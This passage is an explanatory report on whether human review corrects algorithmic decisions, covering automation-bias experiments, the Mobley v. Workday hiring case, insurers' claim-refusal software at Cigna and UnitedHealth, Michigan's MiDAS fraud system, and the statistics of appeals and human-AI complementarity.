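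A low opinion of the tool only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as the association of White men with well-paid jobs. When the bias ran against the stereotypes, their choices changed by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily if they already know about it. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it gives employers reason to test for unfamiliar biases as well as obvious ones.

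Half of the participants took an implicit-association test before choosing. The test times how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status, to detect associations the person may not be aware of. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The result also averages over rounds with and without recommendations, so it does not show that the test helped anyone resist a biased tool's recommendations.

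In its statement about the study, the University of Washington (2025) says that companies might reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training. That is worth trying, but the evidence is thin. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so any benefit may come from reminding people about stereotypes. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says in the same statement that the people who build these systems also need to make them less biased.

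### Professionals who often ignored the tool

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The human resources staff chose whom to hire for a task of adding up numbers, and the bankers chose whom to lend money to. Each participant saw 12 pairs of real people who had already done the task or played the borrower in a lending game. The researchers paid participants according to how well they chose.

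Some participants chose alone, while others saw grades from one of two tools that the researchers had trained on the applicants' results. The "generic" tool used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" tool left both out. The researchers told participants which tool they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

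Participants followed the two tools equally often, but did not follow either very often. Even when a tool graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either tool. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the participants as averse to algorithms and report observing no automation bias.

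Yet the generic tool changed whom participants chose. They somewhat favoured women without a tool, showed no such preference with the fair tool, and favoured men with the generic tool. The generic tool also made them less likely to choose Italians, and the fair tool did not reduce bias by nationality.

A biased tool can change who gets hired even if recruiters mostly ignore it, because the few decisions it changes all favor the same group. Suppose recruiters make 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, and would pick the woman 520 times without a tool. They are then given a tool that always recommends the man, and it changes their minds in 50 cases, so they pick the woman 470 times. They agree with the tool only 53% of the time and so appear to be judging independently, but 50 fewer women get the job. An employer therefore cannot conclude from a high override rate that its recruiters are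 correcting the tool's bias.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals discussed how they made such decisions. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, but an employer that tells recruiters to "use their judgement" should expect some of them to decide according to what they think the employer wants.

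### Advice that matches a stereotype

People may also correct a tool's errors about some applicants more readily than its errors about others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose work the Joint Research Centre study cites, tested this with decisions about teachers. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Those who believed an algorithm had made the prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who believed a human expert had, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

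Their second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's, so people seem to treat convenient advice this way whatever its source. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made officials more careful.

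Selective adherence can produce discrimination even if the tool makes the same number of mistakes about each group. Suppose software wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 teachers from the majority and 100 from a minority. If reviewers correct 50 of the mistakes about the majority but only 30 of those about the minority, the review helps both groups, yet 50 teachers from the majority and 70 from the minority still have a wrong prediction.

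These results seem to contradict the University of Washington experiment, in which people followed biased recommendations in both directions, largely because the two teams made different comparisons. Wilson and colleagues compared choices made with advice to choices made without it, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared how people responded to advice from an algorithm and from an expert. If 60% of people accept wrong advice whoever gives it, the first comparison will show a large effect and the second will show none. People may therefore accept a lot of wrong advice even when the second comparison finds no automation bias.

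The participants also had different information. Those judging teachers had evidence against the prediction, which they could interpret more or less generously depending on the teacher, while those choosing between equally good CVs had nothing to weigh against the recommendation. People probably follow a tool whatever it recommends when they have no other basis for choosing, and their own preferences probably matter more when the evidence is mixed.

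Even then, a high rate of agreement with stereotyped advice does not prove that people give such advice extra weight. A recruiter might pick the man 60% of the time without advice, and be 10 percentage points more likely to pick either candidate when the tool recommends that candidate. She would then agree with 70% of recommendations to hire the man and 50% of recommendations to hire the woman, although both kinds influence her equally. The Joint Research Centre's results fit this pattern, because participants' own preferences affected their choices as much without a tool as with one. The employer would have to address such a recruiter's preference for men directly, because removing the tool would not change that preference.

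### Does a better tool make recruiters careless?

Recruiters might fail to correct a tool simply because it is usually right. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, explains this with a model of effort. In its simplest form, a recruiter can either accept a recommendation or check the application herself. Let *q* be the probability that the recommendation is right, and let *C* be the cost of checking, as a fraction of what a right decision is worth to her. If checking always reveals the right answer, it gives her 1 − *C*, while accepting the recommendation gives her *q* on average. She checks only if

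*q* < 1 − *C*

If *C* is 0.2, she checks recommendations that are 75% likely to be right and accepts those that are 85% likely to be right. Her decisions are then always right with the worse tool, but right only 85% of the time with the better one. Checking is never perfect in practice, but if it gives the right answer 90% of the time, the worse tool still leads to better decisions as long as *C* is between 0.05 and 0.15.

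To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge whether job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with one of three tools, and those with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy.

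| Tool | Accuracy of the tool alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker tool were only one percentage point more accurate than those with the better tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was clearer on a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, but it was still only borderline statistically significant.

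The effect on time was much stronger. Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the better one. But recruiters with the better tool spent nearly as long as those with no tool, so the difference came more from the weaker tool making people careful than from the better tool making them lazy. Popular accounts have exaggerated the result. In *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none. They were actually slightly more accurate.

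That quotation comes from *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique by the economist Jason Collins (2024). Collins points out that recruiters with the better tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They were right only 74% of the time, so in every 100 applications they overturned about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones. Even recruiters whose tool was always right, and who had been told that it was almost always right, rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

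Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Recruiters read descriptions of the tools that differed in tone as well as in the percentages. For example, the better tool had made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", so nobody can tell which difference affected the recruiters' behaviour. This seems a fair criticism, and it leaves little reason for an employer to buy a worse tool to keep its staff attentive. Recruiters with the weaker tool were right 75% of the time, still 10 percentage points below the better tool by itself.

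Collins concludes that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That follows if the task is simple. Dell'Acqua's recruiters judged one measurable skill from a few facts, and could not talk to the applicant or get any information that the tool lacked. A recruiter who can telephone an applicant to ask about a gap in her work history can get such information.

### Managers who overruled a test

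Real managers do have such information, but a study of actual hiring suggests that many use it badly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses records from 15 firms that had introduced the same online test for applicants. The jobs were similar to data entry or call centre work. The test asked about technical skills, personality and how the applicant would handle situations at work, and software turned the answers into a score of green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the score but could hire anyone they liked.

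The researchers mainly measured how long people stayed in the job. This is a narrow measure of a good hire, but these firms had reason to care about it because half of the workers left within 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

The test helped predict how long workers would stay. According to an earlier draft of *Discretion in Hiring*, workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, those with green scores had stayed 12 days longer than those with yellow scores, and those with yellow scores had stayed 18 days longer than those with red. These gaps probably understate how well the test works, because managers presumably hired only the yellow and red applicants who impressed them in some other way.

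Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired an applicant over someone with a higher test score. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

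A manager might overrule the test to hire a more productive worker, even one likely to leave sooner. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that overruling the test raised productivity. They conclude that managers often overrule it because they are biased or mistaken, as well as because they know more.

The researchers did not randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so other explanations are possible. The records did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after all the green ones turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. A manager might also make more exceptions because the green applicants that month were unusually weak. The researchers tried to allow for both problems but could not rule them out completely.

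The result is also an average across managers' hires. Some of the exceptions may have been excellent decisions, but in the records the bad ones outweighed them, as in the older research on experts and formulas.

Few studies have yet compared the fairness of recruiters, hiring tools and the two together. Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers call such comparisons scarce in their 2026 study of gender bias in recruiting, according to the abstract reproduced by the Danish research group NERDS.

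### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering a dispute about who makes a hiring decision when software scores the applicants and an employer's staff choose among them. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He claims its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

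Workday was not the employer for any of the jobs, so Mobley needs a legal reason to hold it responsible. His main argument is that Workday acted as the employers' agent. On this theory, a company that takes over part of an employer's hiring, such as screening out unsuitable applicants, is also liable for discrimination in that work. Judge Rita Lin allowed the argument to go ahead in July 2024. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling meant that Workday could be liable if Mobley proved them. The judge did not find that the software had discriminated against anyone.

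In May 2025 the court preliminarily approved a collective action on the age claims, and more than 15,000 people have opted in. In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Claims under California law survived because the company has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). The plaintiffs are also seeking a class action (BIN 1230, September 2026, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*). The proposed classes allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

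Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two court filings that Workday made in response on 10 November 2026. In the first, Workday opposes the class action and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The plaintiffs object to three features. One compares a CV with a job advert, another measures how well an application matches the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Workday says that two companies built these features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It adds that the proposed classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years.

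In the second filing, Workday asks the court to break up the age collective. Members must show that its software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI did so. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). If Workday wins, the 15,000 members would have to sue individually, which few people can afford to do over a single rejected application.

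The experiments give some reason to think that a vendor may have a part in a hiring decision even when a recruiter makes the final choice. Participants in the University of Washington study made every choice themselves but still followed the recommendations closely. The study did not test whether Workday's software is biased, or whether recruiters at its customers saw the scores and acted on them. The plaintiffs allege both, and the court has not yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

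Workday's argument about its customers' different settings is mainly relevant to whether the applicants can sue together. If hundreds of employers used the features in different ways, each applicant's case may need its own evidence. Human involvement can therefore make it harder for applicants to challenge a tool as a group, even if recruiters rarely correct it.

Employers' records could largely show whether recruiters or the software decided. If recruiters never opened the applications the software ranked lowest, the software effectively rejected those applicants. If recruiters opened and rejected them, the software's influence is harder to measure, because the recruiters might have rejected the same people without it. Since each employer can switch the features on or off, an investigator could compare one employer's choices before and after it began using them, provided the jobs and applicants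 had not changed much.

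## What does human review of insurance and benefit decisions amount to?

Journalists have obtained records of how staff worked with software at two of America's largest health insurers, and a court has ordered one of the companies to hand over more records. Both companies say that doctors make the decision to refuse a claim on medical grounds. The records suggest that an insurer can have doctors sign every refusal without getting much independent judgement from them.

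### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") uses software to compare claims with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for each illness. If a test or treatment doesn't match the patient's diagnosis, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor the company employs to review claims. Many American states require such a review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

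In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's doctors signed claim refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of nearly 80 full-time doctors over the two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

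One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and the test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

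PxDx also made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims. Former executives told ProPublica that Cigna had paid many of these claims because an ordinary refusal, which a nurse and then a doctor had to review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, which is less than individual review would have cost. The need for a doctor's time had protected patients with small claims, and batch signing removed that protection even though doctors still signed the refusals.

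Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care, which is true, but a patient whose claim is refused can still get the bill. But Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's development, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx cases. He defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse.

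Muney may be right about many of the claims, since a test that doesn't fit the diagnosis is often unnecessary. Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. The evidence that doctors barely reviewed the claims is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how many patients lost money they were owed.

Two Cigna members have sued in California, where insurers must investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. They argue that PxDx breaks this rule, according to The Hospitalist. The case was still pending in late September 2026 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

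### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

A doctor at Cigna could sign a refusal without knowing anything about the patient, but many of the staff at naviHealth know their patients well. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for insurers after patients leave hospital. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of six million others, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and estimates how long the patient will need to stay before going home.

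Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder who lived alone. The software predicted that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited this estimate when stating that she no longer qualified for care. Two days later, on day 17, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

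An estimate like this can be accurate on average and still be a poor reason to stop one person's care. If half of the patients like Walter go home before day 17, the other half need longer. Somebody had to look at how she was recovering to tell which half she was in.

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), STAT later reported that naviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the software predicted, then narrowed it to 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database dates the targets to 2022 and 2023 and describes a case manager who said that naviHealth fired her for missing her target and falling behind on paperwork.

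For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The Online News Association's *Denied by AI* describes the figure as an overall target, so some patients could presumably stay longer if others left early. But a case manager with 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 15 days, would have only three extra days to share among them. If one patient needed an extra week, the case manager would have to send others home early or miss the target.

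UnitedHealth denies that the software decides who gets care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) sets out its account of the process. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other clinicians, review patients during their stays. They can approve more care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The company says the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to help choose when to review a patient, though the company says they ultimately rely on their own clinical judgement.

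Even if this account is accurate, the software could still have a large influence on refusals. A patient loses coverage only after somebody asks whether she still needs care. If the prediction determines when a coordinator asks, and a target discourages the coordinator from approving more days, more cases will reach the medical directors around the predicted date, though each refusal would still be issued under a physician's name. Walter's records are also hard to reconcile with the claim that medical directors don't rely on the software, although hers is a single case from 2019 with a different insurer.

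### What the courts have decided

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it had used nH Predict in place of doctors.

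In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survived allege breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with it. UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about claims, and the plaintiffs say the company broke that promise. The surviving claims are narrower than the public debate about the case, because they depend on who made the decisions rather than on whether patients needed more care.

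The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and what the company's internal AI review board said about it. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. The magistrate judge left the central question, whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage, for later in the case.

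On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a new defence (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from claiming damages on the ground that a price filed with a regulator was too high. It matters because the plaintiffs want compensation for premiums as well as lost care. They argue that members paid for a review by professionals and did not get it (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The judge also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

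UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days after the hearing, denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class. Until it does, the case covers only the named plaintiffs. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

A US Senate subcommittee also investigated, and in October 2024 its majority staff published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. The Minnesota court cites the report's finding that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff, training and procedures along with its software, so we can't tell from the refusal rate how much of the increase came from the predictions.

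Refusal rates can also mislead in comparisons between insurers. In 2024 UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of prior authorization requests across all its Medicare Advantage plans, the highest share among the large insurers, while Elevance refused 4.2%, according to KFF. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one, so each company refused about 13 requests for every 100 members. If an insurer stops requiring approval for routine treatments, its refusal rate will rise even if its reviewers are no stricter.

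### Michigan's false accusations of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software that accused people of fraud with human review in only some cases. MiDAS compared what people had said in their benefit claims with their employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that they no longer used. If the person did not reply in time, the system found them guilty. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

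The agency later reviewed about 40,000 findings that the software had made alone and reversed around 85% of them. An earlier review of some 22,000 cases had found an error rate of 93%. Staff had taken some part in about 22,600 other findings, and the agency reversed roughly 44% of those.

The lower rate suggests that people caught some of the errors, although staff may also have handled cases with stronger evidence of fraud. Almost half of the accusations that staff helped to make were still wrong. A discrepancy between two records can have many innocent causes, such as an employer's typing error or a payment entered in the wrong week. Staff reviewing cases the system had flagged had to check whether the records disagreed and also recognize that a discrepancy was a poor reason to suspect anyone.

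The agency stopped issuing findings by computer alone in 2015 and settled a federal lawsuit in 2017. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people it had falsely accused.

### What successful appeals can and cannot show

People can appeal in cases like these, as is often pointed out, but KFF's 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage show that they appealed against only 11.5% of refusals. They won 80.7% of those appeals at least in part.

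The people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so the reversal of about 80% of appealed refusals does not show that about 80% of all refusals were wrong. Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests, get 115 appeals and reverse 93 refusals, close to the national figures, and every appeal reaches the right result. The insurers could still differ widely in how many of their other 885 refusals were wrong.

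| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 200 | 600 |
| Wrongly refused patients who appeal, and win | 93 of 200 | 93 of 600 |
| Correctly refused patients who appeal, and lose | 22 of 800 | 22 of 400 |
| Success rate on appeal | 81% | 81% |
| Wrongful refusals among those nobody appealed | 107 of 885 (12%) | 507 of 885 (57%) |

Insurer B makes three times as many mistakes, but the published figures would be identical because its patients are less likely to appeal a wrongful refusal. If we know only that 93 of 115 appeals succeeded, the number of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 93 to 978.

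We cannot assume that unappealed refusals are mostly correct, because whether people appeal probably depends as much on how much money is at stake, who helps them and how ill they are as on whether they are right. If people appealed mainly when they had a good case, we would expect appeals to succeed more often where a smaller share of refusals was appealed. The 2022 figures for traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, fit this pattern quite well. Patients and suppliers appealed 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and similar supplies, and 63.9% of these appeals succeeded. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of refusals, and 26.3% of these appeals succeeded. But among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest success rate (51.0%).

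The same problem affects the most widely repeated claim about nH Predict, that it has a "90% error rate". Potter explains that this figure comes from the Lokken complaint and is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed. According to The Hospitalist, the complaint also alleges that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are correct, the 90% rate is based on about two refusals in every 1,000, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the other 998.

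An insurer or regulator would have to have independent doctors review the files from a random sample of unappealed refusals to estimate the true error rate. Michigan's agency did something similar when it reviewed its fraud findings, so its error rates are much more informative than any appeal statistic.

### Why appeals put little pressure on an insurer

Appeals would give insurers a reason to be careful if wrongful refusals regularly cost them money. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. Suppose it refused 1,000 claims for a $350 test, every refusal was wrong, and every appeal succeeded. Cigna would pay for 50 tests and keep the $332,500 it owed for the other 950. Each appeal would have to cost the company more than $6,650, on top of the test itself, to make the refusals unprofitable. Such an insurer has the same incentive as one that sets its decision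 threshold by counting only its own losses.

Appealing is also slow, and the people who need to do it are often very ill. Ross and Herman describe Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020 and whose doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The software predicted a nursing-home stay of 15 days. A couple of days after the predicted date, her family learned that UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying. She lost her first two appeals, the second of which was decided by an outside organisation. A judge ruled in her favour in late November, after she had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000. Her daughter said she had made about 100 phone calls.

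An executive at a New York hospice told STAT that some patients with less than three months to live face an appeals process of up to two and a half years. A ruling after a patient's death may reimburse the family, but it comes too late for the patient to receive the care.

A patient can't easily challenge a prediction she doesn't know about. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, said she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

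Even a successful appeal usually changes only one decision. Van Terheyden got his $350, but his appeal did not require Cigna to review the other vitamin D tests it had refused to cover for the same reason.

### Will Medicare's own pilot do better?

WISeR, the federal trial of AI-assisted prior authorization, has safeguards that PxDx apparently lacked, including a clinician's review of every refusal, unlimited resubmissions and government audits. The trial is running in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds, some treatments for orthopaedic pain, and implanted nerve stimulators.

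The companies that run the reviews earn a share of the savings. They lose this payment when a claim succeeds on appeal, but that rule will have little effect unless people appeal often. In 2022 traditional Medicare refused 72,029 prior authorization requests, and 1,323 of those refusals (1.8%) were overturned at the first level of appeal. If the same share applied to WISeR, a company would keep its payment for about 98 of every 100 refusals. Resubmissions are much easier for a doctor's office than appeals and may correct many more errors. If they don't, most of the pressure to be accurate will have to come from the audits.

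WISeR's refusal rate will be hard to interpret by itself. Traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of prior authorization requests in 2024, before the trial began, but for a different set of services. It would be more useful to know how often the companies' clinicians overrule the software's proposed refusals, how long they spend on each one, and how often an auditor who reads the same file agrees with them. If clinicians almost never disagree with the software but auditors often do, the clinicians are adding little.

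### When can a reviewer afford to disagree?

In the experiments on automation bias, participants could see evidence that the software was wrong and lost nothing by acting on it. Reviewers at insurance companies may not have such evidence, and they may have something to lose by overruling the software.

A reviewer who cannot see the patient's file has no basis for disagreeing with the software. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent to them for refusal lacked even basic information such as the patient's sex. Even a conscientious doctor trained to be sceptical of software could not have learned whether van Terheyden needed his test by studying the screen for ten minutes.

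Reviewers need time to read a file as well as access to it. Suppose a claims doctor works seven hours a day and needs ten minutes to read a file properly. She can review 42 cases a day. If her employer expects 200, she has about two minutes for each, so she must skim them all or read some and sign the rest unread. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who takes the time to read files looks slow on such a scorecard, which doesn't count the mistakes she catches.

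The case managers at naviHealth described a problem that more time would not have solved. They knew their patients and could read the notes, but they had a target for the outcome of their reviews, so a manager who correctly gave a patient another week did worse by the company's measure than one who didn't. Quotas for speed discourage checking, but targets for outcomes are worse because they penalize reviewers for acting on what they find.

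Pay can have the same effect even if nobody sets an explicit target. A clinician at a WISeR company may earn a fixed salary, but her employer earns more when she refuses requests. Whether this affects her decisions depends on how her managers treat her when she approves many of them. Any penalty for disagreeing with the software falls on her, while the patient is harmed if she wrongly agrees.

The social psychologist Spatola (2026) makes a similar argument about public agencies in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Spatola writes that time pressure, performance incentives and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials to rely on an AI system. People who get used to receiving direct answers may also become worse at noticing errors, even obvious ones. If that is right, a reviewer who spends a year signing refusals quickly to meet a quota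 may not start reading carefully as soon as the quota is lifted.

An organisation's own records can reveal much of this. Software logs can show whether a reviewer opened the file and for how long, and personnel records can show what happened to reviewers who often disagreed with the software. The Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce records going back to November 2017 of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. If coordinators who kept patients in care beyond the predicted date got worse evaluations, the company will find it hard to argue that the prediction was only a guide.

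## When does a reviewer reduce errors, and what helps?

A reviewer who has the patient's file, enough time and no quota can still make an insurer's decisions worse. She corrects some of the software's mistakes, but she also overrides some correct recommendations.

Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of its wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right ones. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

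*e* − *de* + *f*(1 − *e*)

This is lower than *e* only if

*de* > *f*(1 − *e*)

If software alone makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 40% of them leaves 60. If she also overrides 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, she adds 45 errors, and the total is 105, which is worse than having no reviewer. If she overrides only 2% of them, she adds 18, and the total is 78.

More accurate software makes the condition harder to meet. When *e* is 1%, *d* must be more than 99 times *f*. A reviewer who corrects four of the ten errors in 1,000 cases does not reduce the total number of errors if she also wrongly overrides four of the 990 correct decisions.

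For yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer reduces errors exactly when more than half of their overrides are right. In the first example, 40 of the reviewer's 85 overrides were right (47%), and in the second, 40 of 58 were (69%). An organisation can therefore test its reviewers by having independent experts re-examine a sample of the overrides, even if it doesn't know how accurate the software is.

The comparisons so far count every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the decision threshold, that a wrongful refusal of treatment does $40,000 of harm and a wrongful approval $10,000. The reviewer who ends up with 105 errors checks 1,000 recommended refusals. She gets treatment for 40 patients who need it, which prevents $1.6 million of harm, and approves 45 unnecessary treatments, which do $450,000 of harm. Her review reduces harm by $1.15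 million overall, although it increases the number of errors. If she checked 1,000 recommended approvals with the same skill, she would prevent $400,000 of harm and cause $1.8 million. Given these harms, she should override a refusal if she is more than 20% sure that it is wrong, but an approval only if she is more than 80% sure.

### What happens when people and AI decide together

Complementarity means that a human and a machine together decide better than either does alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for it in 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average results by the typical spread of individual results. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

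On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite effects. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%.

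Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. This is plausible, though the experiments did not test it directly. If they are right, an organisation that buys software because it outperforms its staff may not be able to rely on those staff to correct it.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a performance loss when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as they do when they accept or reject an applicant. Performance seemed to improve when people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but that gain could be due to chance.

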